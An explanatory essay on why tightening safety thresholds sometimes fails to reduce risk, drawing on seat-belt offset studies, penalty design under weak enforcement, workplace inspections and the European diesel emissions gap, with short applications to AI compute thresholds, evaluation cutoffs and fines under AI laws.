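# How firms respond to stricter safety thresholds, and when tightening fails to reduce risk

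## What a stricter threshold changes, and how it can fail

A safety threshold is a stated value of a measured quantity that determines what a firm may do or which duties it has. Governments set thresholds in law for exhaust gases, bank capital and workplace hazards, and some companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) have set their own. When a regulator tightens a threshold, harm often falls, as expected, but not always. For years, European diesel cars met increasingly strict pollution limits in the laboratory while their emissions on the road barely changed.

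US airport security after the attacks of 11 September 2001 illustrates one way this can happen, though the rule there was a screening procedure and not a numerical limit. A new federal agency took charge, and checks on passengers and baggage became slower and stricter. Abdukadirov (2013), in *The Unintended Consequences of Safety Regulation*, a study from the market-oriented Mercatus Center, reports that the extra hassle led 6 percent of passengers to drive instead of fly, particularly on shorter routes. The risk of death per mile is 8.9 times as high by car as by air. One estimate he cites links more than 100 road deaths to the switch in the fourth quarter of 2002 alone. Nobody can count the attacks that screening prevented, so these figures don't settle whether total harm rose, but they do show that a rule can make the activity it covers safer while shifting some of the danger elsewhere.

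### Limits and triggers

A limit is a threshold that a product may not exceed, such as grams of pollutant per kilometre. A trigger is a threshold above which extra duties or safeguards apply. Stringency is how demanding a threshold is, and a lower limit and a lower trigger are both stricter. (Where a rule sets a minimum, as bank capital rules do, the stricter line is the higher one.)

Lowering a limit from 100 to 80 makes every product between 80 and 100 illegal, so its maker must improve it, withdraw it or break the law. Lowering a trigger from 100 to 80 lets those products stay on sale unchanged but gives their makers duties such as testing or reporting. A lower trigger therefore reduces harm only as far as those duties do, and extending a duty that is only paperwork to more firms adds paperwork without reducing harm.

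A regulator can also leave a threshold where it is and make the duties above it heavier, which gives firms near the threshold a stronger reason to stay under it. Economists look for this response in bunching, an unusual concentration of firms or products just on the favourable side of a threshold. Bunching alone is weak evidence of failure, since a manufacturer just under an emissions limit may have cut its emissions to get there.

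AI has three main kinds of threshold. A compute threshold takes effect when a developer uses more than a set number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) to train a model; the European Union's AI Act contains one. A capability threshold is a described level of dangerous ability at which a developer promises to add safeguards or halt. An evaluation cutoff is the test result at which a model counts as having reached a capability threshold. Moving the cutoff makes the capability threshold stricter or laxer in practice, even if the published wording stays the same.

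### Residual risk as a sum

Residual risk is the expected harm that remains after firms have responded to the rule, including harm moved elsewhere. A simple piece of accounting keeps track of it. List every relevant activity, inside the rule and outside it. Let a be the amount of an activity and h its hazard, meaning the expected harm per unit. Residual risk R is then the sum of the products:

R = a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + aₙhₙ

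This identity is true by definition, so it can't be used to predict outcomes, but it is useful because anyone who claims that a rule worked or made things worse has to account for every term. The direct effect of tightening is the change in R if every firm reduced the hazard as the regulator intended and changed nothing else. The rest of the change in R comes from how firms actually respond.

A real reduction lowers the hazard of the regulated activity through redesign or better practice. Gaming improves the measured result without a matching improvement in the hazard. A non-compliant firm carries on as before and risks the sanction. It has a financial reason to do so when complying costs more than the expected penalty, which is the sanction multiplied by the chance that the authority imposes it. For example, a $1 million fine with a 5 percent chance of being imposed is an expected penalty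 of $50,000. Leakage occurs when a hazardous activity moves to firms, places or stages that the rule does not cover. A firm may also fund the new requirement by cutting other precautions, which raises hazards that nobody is measuring. If it withdraws the product instead, the result depends on what its customers do next.

In *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, Paz (2025) expects several of these responses in AI policy. He argues that developers will split up or rebrand systems to avoid thresholds, shift functions to other organisations or jurisdictions, and leave risk with downstream users. He offers no measurements, so these are hypotheses for AI.

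A simple example shows how much responses to a stricter limit can change the total hazard. Suppose a regulated product has 100 units in use and a hazard of 5 per unit, while an unregulated substitute has 20 units in use and a hazard of 9 per unit. The regulator tightens the limit, which should reduce the regulated product's hazard from 5 to 4 per unit.

| What happens | Regulated product | Substitute | Residual risk |
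|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 100 × 5 | 20 × 9 | 680 |
| All firms comply, nothing else changes | 100 × 4 | 20 × 9 | 580 |
| A quarter of the units stay non-compliant | 75 × 4 + 25 × 5 | 20 × 9 | 605 |
| Firms improve only the test result | 100 × 5 | 20 × 9 | 680 |
| Firms comply but cut other precautions, adding 1.5 per unit | 100 × 5.5 | 20 × 9 | 730 |
| 10 units move to the substitute | 90 × 4 | 30 × 9 | 630 |
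| 20 units move to the substitute | 80 × 4 | 40 × 9 | 680 |
| 30 units move to the substitute | 70 × 4 | 50 × 9 | 730 |
| Firms withdraw 30 units and buyers go without | 70 × 4 | 20 × 9 | 460 |

An offset is a response that cancels part or all of the intended reduction in risk. A backfire is an outcome in which residual risk is higher under the stricter threshold than under the laxer one. Most lines in the table are offsets, and only the two that end at 730 are backfires. The direct effect reduces risk by 100, and each unit that moves to the substitute adds back 5 (9 minus 4), so the reduction is gone once 20 units have moved. When 30 units leave the regulated market, the total is 460 if the buyers go without and 730 if they switch to the substitute.

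By the same rough calculation, if 6 percent of air miles had moved to the road, airport screening would have had to cut the risk of flying by about half to keep total risk from rising. The reduction needed was actually smaller, because the people who switched tended to take shorter trips.

Tightening a threshold can also reduce risk at one step and increase it at the next. Suppose tightening to 4 moves 10 units to the substitute, and tightening further to 3 moves 40. Residual risk falls from 680 to 630, then rises to 720. An effect that changes direction as stringency rises is called non-monotone, and a study of the first step alone would not show the reversal.

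A stricter standard can reduce total risk while increasing it for some people. American regulators required cars to have air bags after crash tests with a dummy the size of an adult man. Later research that Abdukadirov cites found that air bags cut deaths among adults by 24 percent but raised them by 34 percent among children under 10. By the federal agency's count, air bags had saved at least 1,664 lives by 1996 and had killed at least 32 children. In 1997 the agency amended the rule to allow less forceful air bags.

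### Peltzman and the seat-belt studies

The best-known claim that people's responses can cancel a safety rule comes from Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago. In 1966 the United States adopted its first federal car-safety rules, which required seat belts and other devices in all new vehicles. Peltzman estimated what the death rate would have been without the rules and compared it with the actual rate. His 1975 article concluded that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023). He argued that drivers who feel protected take less care, so crashes become less deadly for the people in the car but more frequent, and pedestrians bear some of the added harm.

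Studies responding to Peltzman reached different conclusions. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) cited research in which seat belts and federal design standards substantially reduced deaths among car occupants. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some careless driving in time-series data, but the engineering benefits appeared to far outweigh it. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model on richer data and found little or no offset. *Buckle up or slow down?* (Chirinko and Harper, 1993) found an offset that was imprecisely estimated but large enough to make the rules less effective. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) reported that most tests had found some offsetting, but that most had also relied on aggregate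 data. Aggregate totals change for many reasons at once, so it is hard to isolate how drivers respond to seat belts.

The economists Cohen and Einav published a cleaner test in 2003, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*. American states began to require seat belts at different times, starting with New York in December 1984, so Cohen and Einav could compare states from 1983 to 1997. They separated deaths inside cars from deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Seat belts don't protect people outside cars, so if belts make drivers careless, deaths in that second group should rise with belt use.

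People buckle up when driving is dangerous, so high belt use and high deaths can appear together even if nobody has become careless. Earlier studies of belt use could therefore mistake dangerous conditions for careless driving. Cohen and Einav avoided this by using only the changes in belt use that the laws produced. They could reproduce some of the earlier findings of careless driving without this correction, but once they applied it, the effect on people outside cars became statistically insignificant, while deaths inside cars clearly fell.

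Their estimates were still smaller than the government's. They calculated that raising belt use from 68 to 90 percent would save about 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, while the official figure was 5,536. A rule can fall short of its forecast because the forecast was too high, so this gap is not evidence of an offset. Enforcement also mattered, because it changed the expected penalty for breaking the same requirement. Laws that let the police stop a driver for not wearing a belt raised use by about 22 percentage points. Laws that let them fine only drivers already stopped for something else raised it by about 11.

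*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) replicated the study and extended the data to 2019. The more strictly enforced laws were associated with 5 to 9 percent fewer deaths among car occupants, and the main estimates again showed no rise in deaths outside cars. Some estimates that give populous states more weight do show a rise after states moved from weaker to stronger enforcement, so a partial offset remains possible, but a complete one is much less plausible. In Cohen and Einav's period, roughly 35,000 occupants and 5,000 other people died in traffic each year. Cancelling even a 5 percent fall in occupant deaths would have required a 35 percent rise among everyone else, far more than the main estimates show.

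Peltzman has since called his 1975 study "a primitive piece of work". In a 2016 interview, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he maintained that his critics accept the basic theory but dispute the size of the response. He argued that some offset always follows because a regulation stops people from doing what they wanted to do but doesn't stop them from wanting it.

That reasoning applies to firms, but the seat-belt numbers can't be used to estimate how much firms offset. A careless driver risks injuring himself, whereas a firm that moves a hazardous process to a site the rule doesn't cover may bear little of the harm, and it can pay lawyers and engineers to look for such opportunities. Offsets by firms could well be larger than offsets by drivers, but only evidence about firms can show whether they are.

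### Futility and perversity as stock arguments

Predictions that a reform will fail are much older than car-safety rules. Hirschman (1988), in *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*, a lecture that grew into his 1991 book *The Rhetoric of Reaction*, traced them back to the French Revolution and sorted them into three types. The perversity thesis holds that a reform will produce the opposite of its aim, the futility thesis that it will change nothing that matters, and the jeopardy thesis that it will endanger some earlier achievement. In the terms used above, perversity is a claim of backfire and futility is a claim of complete offset. Sunstein (2022), in *The rhetoric of reaction redux*, points out that Peltzman's finding was one of futility.

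Hirschman accepted that perverse effects occur, but he thought people claim them far more often than they happen. For example, he wrote that some drivers may relax when they wear seat belts, but that the total number of fatal accidents is quite unlikely to go up. He had encountered such a claim earlier in Colombia, where most local accounts held that a 1936 land reform had only led landowners to eject the tenants it was supposed to help. After going through the historical record, he concluded that the law had produced a variety of useful results.

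He also gave a more general reason for doubt, which is that policymaking is repetitive, so officials have a good chance of noticing a perverse tendency and correcting it. The 1997 air-bag amendment fits this argument well. The argument is weaker when officials see only the test result, as with the diesel cars, because the result doesn't show the problem.

A claim of failure can be a cliché and still be right in a particular case, and Hirschman said he was not judging the substance of the welfare debates he described. Sunstein advises testing each claim empirically. He also warns that critics often call a measure "futile" when its effect is merely small relative to the problem. His example is an anti-smoking measure that prevents 1,000 of the roughly 480,000 premature deaths from smoking in the United States each year. That is a small share of the total, but at his assumed value of $10 million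 per life, it is worth about $10 billion.

### Risk and cost

Whether a rule reduced risk is a separate question from whether it was worth having. A stricter threshold can lower residual risk but cost more than the reduction is worth, and a rule with a large offset can still be worthwhile if it costs little. In the airport case, the road deaths count toward total risk, while the time that travellers lost to screening counts as a cost. Abdukadirov cites an estimate that this time was worth $2.76 billion in 2005.

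The two accounts overlap in an argument by the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky. He argued that some of the money spent on complying with regulation would otherwise have gone to people's health and safety, so an expensive enough rule creates risk. The argument rests on the link between income and mortality, and applying it to a particular rule requires estimating how much health the money would otherwise have bought.

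## Standards with limited penalties: when firms choose not to comply

A firm that finds a stricter standard too expensive can ignore it and risk a fine. In 1979 the economists W. Kip Viscusi and Richard Zeckhauser showed how this choice can make a tighter standard produce more harm. They were considering workplace safety, where enforcement was very weak. In 1975 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American agency responsible for it, fined firms an average of $26 per violation and made about one inspection for every 50 firms. The expected fine for a violation was therefore about 52 cents. In *The Impact of Occupational Safety and Health Regulation*, Viscusi (1979) concluded that OSHA's penalties were too low to create an effective financial incentive.

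Viscusi and Zeckhauser assumed that the penalty is a fixed sum, however badly the firm falls short. When the regulator tightens the standard, the firms that still comply take more care. But for some firms compliance now costs more than the expected penalty, so they stop complying. Because the penalty is the same whether they fall just short or do nothing, they have no reason under the rule to keep up even the precautions they took before. According to the summary in Jones's *Standard setting with incomplete enforcement revisited* (1989), Viscusi and Zeckhauser advised that an agency without the resources to enforce full compliance should usually choose a less stringent standard than it otherwise would.

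### A fixed penalty

Suppose every firm starts with a hazard of 1, and a standard s requires it to reduce that hazard to 1 − s. Higher values of s are stricter, and s = 1 means eliminating the hazard. Meeting the standard costs a firm c × s², where c is a cost factor that varies between firms and is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Squaring s makes each further improvement more expensive than the last. The expected penalty for missing the standard is 0.25, so a firm complies if

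c × s² ≤ 0.25, or equivalently c ≤ 0.25 / s²

Since the cost factors are evenly spread, 0.25 / s² is also the share of firms that comply, up to a maximum of 100 percent. At s = 0.3 all firms comply, and the average hazard is 0.70. At s = 0.5 compliance costs the firm with the highest cost factor 0.25, so all firms still comply and the average falls to 0.50. At s = 0.8 only 39 percent comply. Those firms reduce their hazard to 0.2, but the rest stay at 1, so the average rises to 0.69. At s = 1 a quarter of firms comply and the average is 0.75, which is higher than under the most lenient of the four standards.

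The total reduction peaks at s = 0.5, where the firm with the highest compliance costs is indifferent between complying and paying the penalty. Beyond that point, making the standard 1 percent stricter increases each complying firm's reduction by 1 percent but cuts the number of complying firms by about 2 percent, because compliance costs rise with the square of s.

This result depends on compliance costs rising steeply with the standard. If compliance cost c × s instead, the extra care taken by firms that comply would exactly offset the care lost from firms that stop complying, and the average hazard would stay at 0.75 for every standard above 0.25. The result also depends on how costs vary across firms. Suppose half the firms have a cost factor of 0.1 and half have a factor of 1. The average hazard then jumps from 0.50 to about 0.75 as soon as the standard passes 0.5, because all the high-cost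 firms stop complying at once. It falls back to 0.50 at s = 1 as the low-cost firms continue to improve. A regulator who doesn't know firms' costs would have trouble telling whether tightening does harm, or where the harm starts.

### Jones's reply

Jones showed that the advice to hold back depends on how the penalty varies with the size of the violation. Heyes (2000), in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, calls the economics behind her reply the principle of marginal deterrence. The total penalty affects whether a firm violates a standard, but once it has decided to, the extent of the violation depends only on what each additional unit of violation costs, which is zero when the penalty is fixed.

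Now change the example so that a firm expects to pay 0.5 for each unit by which it falls short. If it reduces its hazard by x, its total cost is

c × x² + 0.5 × (s − x)

Once a firm with cost factor c has reduced its hazard by x, it pays 2cx per unit to reduce it slightly further and saves 0.5 per unit in penalties. It therefore keeps reducing the hazard until x = 0.25 / c or until it meets the standard s, whichever comes first. For example, a firm with a cost factor of 0.5 reduces its hazard by 0.5 when the standard requires 0.8, so it violates the standard but still achieves more than half of the required reduction.

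| Standard s | Firms complying, fixed penalty | Average hazard, fixed penalty | Firms complying, penalty per unit | Average hazard, penalty per unit | Average hazard, penalty per unit capped at 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100% | 0.70 | 83% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 0.50 | 50% | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 0.8 | 39% | 0.69 | 31% | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 25% | 0.75 | 25% | 0.40 | 0.75 |

With a penalty per unit, tightening the standard no longer backfires. At s = 1, a quarter of firms comply under either penalty, but the average hazard is 0.75 under one and 0.40 under the other, so compliance rates are a poor guide to this effect.

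Part of that gap comes from the size of the penalty. A firm that does nothing at s = 1 expects to pay 0.5 under the per-unit rule, twice the fixed penalty. Raising the fixed penalty to 0.5 would bring the average hazard at s = 1 down to 0.50, so size accounts for most of the improvement and shape for the rest. There would still be a turning point, but at about 0.71 instead of 0.5. The average hazard there would be 0.29, lower than anything in the table, and any further tightening would raise it. A fixed penalty can therefore work very well if the regulator knows where the turning point is and doesn't tighten the standard beyond it.

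In the last column, the penalty grows with the shortfall up to a cap of 0.25. Tightening the standard backfires again, because firms with high costs reach the cap unless they make a large improvement, and beyond that point a larger shortfall adds no penalty.

Jones also reviewed American inspection and penalty policies. She found that expected penalties varied with the violation in several ways, and she argued that the policies in recent environmental statutes called for agencies to compensate for weak enforcement with stricter standards, the opposite of what Viscusi and Zeckhauser advised. The example shows why this can make sense. If all firms complied, a regulator aiming for an average hazard of 0.50 would set s at 0.5. Under the per-unit penalty, many firms fall short, so the regulator has to set s at about 0.68 to get the same result.

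### Limits of a proportional fine

When the fine is proportional to the excess over the standard, tightening the standard doesn't reduce pollution by firms that are already violating it. Harford (1987) derived this result in *Self-Reporting of Pollution and the Firm's Behavior under Imperfectly Enforceable Regulations*. A violating firm cuts its pollution until a further cut would cost more than the fine it saves. The standard doesn't affect that comparison, so the firm pollutes the same amount wherever the standard is set, just as it would under a tax on pollution. In the worked example, the firm with a cost factor of 1 reduces its hazard by 0.25 whether the standard is 0.5, 0.8 or 1. Tightening only increases its fines, and the whole improvement comes from firms that were complying before. Harford found that a stricter standard generally does reduce violators' pollution when the fine rises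 faster than the excess.

In this model, firms also report their own emissions and can misreport them. A higher fine for excess pollution makes them pollute less, but if the fine is linear, it very probably widens the gap between what they emit and what they report. A regulator who relies on those reports would then overestimate the improvement.

Under proportional fines, tightening a standard can even increase pollution if firms can contest the fines. Heyes describes a 1989 model by Kambhu in which a firm can spend money on reducing pollution or on lawyers who reduce its fine. A stricter standard makes the fine larger, so lawyers become a better investment. With good lawyers, the firm pays only part of the fine for each unit of excess pollution, so it has less reason to clean up. In Kambhu's model, tightening always makes violators pollute more. Heyes notes that this result is certain only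 because of the model's particular assumptions, including the linear fine, but he considers the basic insight useful.

Evidence on violators fits partial effort better than the all-or-nothing choice. Heyes reports an early White House study of industrial air pollution in which 65 percent of sources were in violation, but only 11 percent of the time, and excess emissions amounted to 10 percent of the standards. Firms that had given up would have exceeded the limits by much more. However, occasional equipment breakdowns would produce a similar pattern, so these figures don't show that penalties caused the effort. The figures may also understate violations, since the General Accounting Office estimated in 1979 that only 3 percent of the sources officially listed as fully compliant with air pollution limits actually were.

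Heyes notes practical limits on raising penalties far enough to make firms comply. Many statutes cap fines, very large and rarely used penalties can seem unfair, and no firm can pay more than it owns. Some large companies have taken advantage of this last limit by putting their most hazardous activities into subsidiaries with few assets.

### What inspections achieve

The turning point depends on the expected penalty, so better enforcement can allow a stricter standard. Viscusi (2006), in *Regulation of Health, Safety, and Environmental Risks*, contrasts two American regimes. A firm's chance of an OSHA inspection was less than 1 in 100 a year, and most studies found that these inspections had little or no effect on safety. Under the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) water pollution rules, plants faced annual inspections and had to file monthly discharge reports, and Viscusi judges their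 record much better.

In a 1990 study of water pollution from American pulp and paper mills, Wesley Magat and Viscusi compared the mills' discharges with their inspection records and estimated that an inspection cut discharges of organic waste by about 20 percent. Mills reported their own discharges, so in principle some of that drop could have come from changes in reporting.

The effects of workplace inspections are hard to measure because inspectors often visit after an accident. Injuries tend to fall after a bad year anyway, which can make an inspection look effective when it wasn't. California's regulator avoided this problem by choosing some workplaces in dangerous industries at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible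 but not chosen. Relative to the comparison group, injury rates fell by 9.4 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 2.1 to 17.7 percent) and the cost of injuries fell by 26 percent. There was no evidence of harm to employment, sales or firms' survival.

In testimony to Congress under the same title, Levine (2012) explained that the team used workers' compensation claims instead of employers' injury logs. Inspectors often find the logs incomplete and order better record-keeping, so recorded injuries can rise after a visit even if the workplace is no more dangerous. The decline in injuries appeared to last at least five years, the longest period the team studied.

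The researchers didn't have the full list from which the regulator had drawn its sample, so they built the comparison group by matching firms on industry, region and size. Because the design fell just short of a randomised trial, the Department of Labor rated the causal evidence as moderate, although it found that the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections.

The same team also studied a larger federal programme that chose workplaces for inspection by a true lottery. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that funded the work, covers 13,251 hazardous workplaces between 2001 and 2010. In the pre-specified analysis, being chosen for inspection reduced serious injuries by 3 percent and an actual inspection reduced them by 4 percent, though neither result quite reached statistical significance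 (p = 0.07). Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, put the reduction at 9 percent over five years, or 2.4 injuries per inspection. One reason for caution about the lower figure is that OSHA later inspected 24 percent of the workplaces that had lost the lottery, and the pre-specified analysis did not adjust for this. The evidence supports a real benefit, but it could be closer to 4 percent than to 9.

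If firms cared only about expected fines, these effects would be surprisingly large, since OSHA's fines are so small. Levine suggests that inspections may also work because employers fix a problem the inspector found, learn something from the visit, or pay more attention to safety. Viscusi adds that OSHA's fines are tiny compared with market incentives for safety, such as the higher wages that workers demand for dangerous jobs. The worked examples leave out these other influences, so they probably overstate how many firms give up on complying when a standard tightens. The inspection studies can't show how many do, because they measured the effects of enforcement while the standards stayed the same.

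### Fines in AI laws

The three main laws on advanced AI models all cap their fines.

| Law | Maximum fine | Cap rises with turnover? | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes | 2 August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | No | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | No | 1 January 2027 |

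New York's legislature had originally passed caps of $10 million and $30 million, and later amendments reduced them.

A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined at most €600 million under the European law. If the chance of a maximum fine were 5 percent, the expected penalty would be €30 million under that law and $50,000 for a single violation under the Californian one. A safeguard or a delayed release could easily cost a large developer more than $50,000. The 5 percent is only an illustration, because there is no useful record from which to estimate the real chance. As of October 2026, the European Commission has had the power to impose these fines for two months, and New York's law has yet to take effect.

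Tying the cap to turnover makes the fine matter to a large company, but once a developer expects the maximum, making the same breach worse adds nothing to the fine. Further breaches can still increase the total in California, where the cap applies to each violation. Below the cap, severity affects the fine. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of an infringement, and Californian penalties also depend on severity, so fines for minor breaches may work more like Jones's variable penalty. But none of the laws has a fixed rate, such as the American water law's fine of up to $25,000 for each day of violation, so a developer can't easily calculate what a slightly worse breach would cost.

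Besides fining a developer, the Commission can order it to restrict or withdraw a model, which could cost the company far more than 3 percent of turnover if the model is its main product. That threat could make strict rules enforceable even with capped fines, if developers believe the Commission would carry it out.

SB 53 gives developers an option that Viscusi and Zeckhauser's firms didn't have. Among other things, the law penalises a large developer for failing to follow the safety framework it wrote. If a commitment becomes too expensive, the developer can avoid a violation by rewriting the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change.

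## European diesel cars: tighter limits, unchanged emissions on the road

A fine that grows with the size of a violation encourages partial improvement, but only if the authority measures the violation correctly. For cars, European authorities relied on a laboratory test. Between 1992 and 2014, Europe introduced six increasingly strict sets of exhaust limits, Euro 1 to Euro 6, and new diesel cars passed the test at every stage. But the first five sets of limits made almost no difference to the cars' on-road emissions of nitrogen oxides (NOx), which contribute to urban air pollution. This mattered more in Europe than elsewhere because diesel had a much larger share of the car market there, as the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT) noted in *Determination of Real-World Emissions from Passenger Vehicles Using Remote Sensing Data* (2018).

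| Standard | Applied to new models from | NOx limit in the laboratory (g/km) | Average on the road (g/km, approximate) | Road emissions as a multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euro 1 | 1992 | 0.97, including hydrocarbons | 1 | – |
| Euro 2 | 1996 | 0.70, including hydrocarbons | 1 | – |
| Euro 3 | 2000 | 0.50 | 1 | 2 |
| Euro 4 | 2005 | 0.25 | 1 | 4 |
| Euro 5 | 2009 | 0.18 | 1 | 5 to 6 |
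| Euro 6, before on-road tests | 2014 | 0.08 | 0.4 to 0.5 | 5 to 6 |
| Euro 6d-TEMP and 6d, with on-road tests | 2017 | 0.08 | Often too low for roadside instruments to detect | – |

The road figures for Euro 1 to early Euro 6 cars are rough conversions from results in *Real-driving emissions from diesel passenger cars measured by remote sensing* (Sjödin, Borken-Kleefeld and colleagues, 2018). The paper pools more than 700,000 roadside measurements taken in Spain, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom between 2011 and 2017, including nearly 200,000 valid readings from diesel cars with an identifiable Euro standard. Euro 5 cars emitted about 1 gram per kilometre, five to six times their limit, and emissions per kilogram of fuel had barely changed since Euro 1. Euro 6 cars emitted about half as much as Euro 5 cars, but their limit had also fallen by more than half, so they exceeded it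 by a similar factor. The pattern was the same in all four countries.

Newer cars may burn less fuel per kilometre, so the table may slightly understate emissions from the oldest ones. Ageing has the opposite effect. Chen and Borken-Kleefeld, in *NOx emissions from diesel passenger cars worsen with age*, found signs that Euro 2 and Euro 3 diesels emit more NOx as they age. Most of those cars were already old when researchers measured them for the pooled study, so they probably emitted more than they had when new. A flat trend across generations could therefore hide an increase in what cars emit when new.

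In an earlier study, *Real-driving emissions from cars and light commercial vehicles*, Chen and Borken-Kleefeld (2014) found that NOx emissions from diesel cars had risen while the limits fell. They used measurements from a single site near Zurich, made every year from 2000 to 2012 in the same season and with virtually the same instrument. The results rule out any substantial improvement on the road over those years, but they don't show that the stricter limits backfired, because nobody knows what later cars would have emitted under the old limits.

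### How the measurements work

In the official test, the New European Driving Cycle, a car ran on rollers for about 20 minutes, following a fixed pattern of speeds that imitated town and motorway driving. The air conditioning was off and the laboratory was at a mild temperature. Manufacturers knew all these conditions in advance.

Roadside remote sensing measures a car's emissions without the driver's cooperation. An instrument shines infrared and ultraviolet light through the exhaust plume of a passing car. Each gas absorbs particular wavelengths, so researchers can work out the ratio of NOx to carbon dioxide (CO₂). Because the CO₂ indicates how much fuel the engine has burned, they can convert this ratio into grams of NOx per kilogram of fuel. A camera photographs the number plate, and registration records provide the model and Euro standard. One reading covers about a second of driving,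 which is too little to judge an individual car, but an instrument can measure thousands of cars a day.

With a portable emissions measurement system, researchers attach sensors to a car and record its emissions second by second over a whole trip. They learn much more about each car but can test far fewer cars. After the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, several governments ran such tests. Some drove cars on a track using a slightly altered version of the official speed pattern, in case the cars' software was programmed to recognise the original.

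Sjödin and colleagues compared portable tests with roadside readings. For Euro 5 cars, 128 portable tests and about 58,000 roadside readings gave nearly the same average emissions. From Euro 5 to Euro 6, emissions fell by 50 percent in the portable tests and 53 percent in the roadside readings. Because the two methods have different weaknesses but agree closely, measurement error is unlikely to explain the gap between laboratory and road emissions. However, the portable tests missed many of the worst models because governments and other testers had covered too little of the market.

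### Why diesel NOx diverged

Chen and Borken-Kleefeld attribute the gap mostly to the difference between engine conditions in the test and in real driving. Until Euro 5, manufacturers controlled diesel NOx mainly by adjusting combustion, for example by feeding some of the exhaust back into the engine. They could set these controls to work well at the speeds, loads and temperatures of the test and less well under other conditions.

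*On-Road Emission Performance of Late Model Diesel and Gasoline Vehicles*, a study by the Swedish Environmental Research Institute (IVL), measured cars in Gothenburg in 2016 and found that Euro 5 diesels emitted about 15 grams of NOx per kilogram of fuel at 25 to 30 °C and 20 to 25 grams at around 10 °C. Cold weather explains only part of the excess over the legal limit, since emissions were several times the limit even at the warmer temperatures.

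The same test worked much better for other pollutants. According to Sjödin and colleagues, on-road NOx emissions from petrol cars had fallen by well over 90 percent from pre-Euro 1 levels, although Euro 5 and Euro 6 petrol cars still exceeded their limits by about 50 percent. Soot from diesel cars fell to very low levels once manufacturers fitted effective particle filters to meet Euro 5. Chen and Borken-Kleefeld explain that the equipment controlling these pollutants works over a wide range of engine conditions. A device installed to pass the test therefore also cleans the exhaust on the road.

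### Lawful fitting and illegal software

Manufacturers used several methods to get better results in the laboratory than on the road, some of which the test rules allowed. Reynaert (2020), in *Abatement Strategies and the Cost of Environmental Regulation*, describes how they prepared a single "golden vehicle" for the official test, using tape and low-resistance tyres. They could also choose engine settings that performed best under test conditions.

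The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 715/2007* (2007), the law behind Euro 5 and Euro 6, required manufacturers to build cars that could comply "in normal use" and banned defeat devices, which make emission controls less effective. But it allowed exceptions, including one for protecting the engine against damage, which some manufacturers used to justify weaker controls in cold weather. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that software which weakened NOx control below 15 °C and above 33 °C was a defeat device, and that engine protection couldn't justify a device that had to operate for most of the year.

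Volkswagen's software was a much clearer violation. It detected when a car was undergoing the official test and fully ran the emission controls only during the test. The company admitted in 2015 that about 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

Such illegal software can't explain the whole gap. TU Dresden's *3 Lessons from the diesel emission scandal* (2025) concludes that excessive NOx was not limited to one manufacturer or country, and that all were implicated. Sjödin and colleagues compared four engine families in Volkswagen's Euro 5 cars, including the three identified in the scandal as having defeat devices, and found no significant differences in emissions.

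*Nitrogen oxide emissions*, an account by the Swiss research institute Empa, reports that average NOx from the affected British cars fell after Volkswagen's repairs by 36 percent for the 1.6-litre engine and almost 22 percent for the 2.0-litre engine. Only about 70 percent of owners had the repair, so the 36 percent average implies a fall of roughly 51 percent for each repaired 1.6-litre car. If such a car had been emitting five to six times the limit, it would still have emitted between two and three times the limit after the repair.

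### A model of real reduction and gaming

A simple model shows why the same limit can produce a large improvement in one case and almost none in another. Suppose a tighter limit requires a firm to reduce its test result by T. It can achieve part of this through a real reduction r, which also occurs on the road, and the rest through gaming g, so that r + g = T. The firm's total cost is

a × r² / 2 + k × g² / 2

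Here a measures how expensive real reductions are, and k measures how expensive gaming is. Both kinds of effort become harder the more the firm does, so it will usually combine them. One more unit of real reduction costs a × r, and one more unit of gaming costs k × g. If one of these were cheaper, the firm would do more of it, so at the lowest total cost the two are equal. Combining a × r = k × g with r + g = T gives

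r = T × k / (a + k)

The real share of each tightening is therefore k / (a + k), which is a quarter when a = 3 and k = 1. If a better test raises k to 27, the share rises to nine tenths.

If the limit tightens by 10 units and k = 1, the firm makes a real reduction of 2.5 units at a total cost of 37.5. If k = 27, the real reduction is 9 units and the total cost is 135. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to resist a better test, which raises k, even if the limit stays the same.

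To get the same 9-unit cut in emissions with the easy test, a regulator would have to tighten the limit by a further 36 units. The firm's cost would rise to 486, because it would spend most of its effort on gaming. Tightening that far would also be impossible if the car's test result started below 36, because the result can't fall below zero. When gaming is cheap, improving the test is a much less wasteful way to reduce emissions than lowering the limit. The same calculation applies wherever a test decides the outcome, including the release of AI models.

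The model doesn't fit all of the diesel record, because it predicts that every tightening reduces real emissions somewhat unless gaming costs nothing. Road emissions stayed flat through Euro 5 and rose in the Zurich data, so either gaming cost almost nothing or something else, such as more powerful engines, was pushing emissions up. Euro 6 then halved road emissions before on-road testing began, so a much larger share of the tightening showed up on the road than before. Sjödin and colleagues point to new equipment on most Euro 6 diesels that removed NOx from the exhaust after combustion, which gave manufacturers another way to reduce it on the road.

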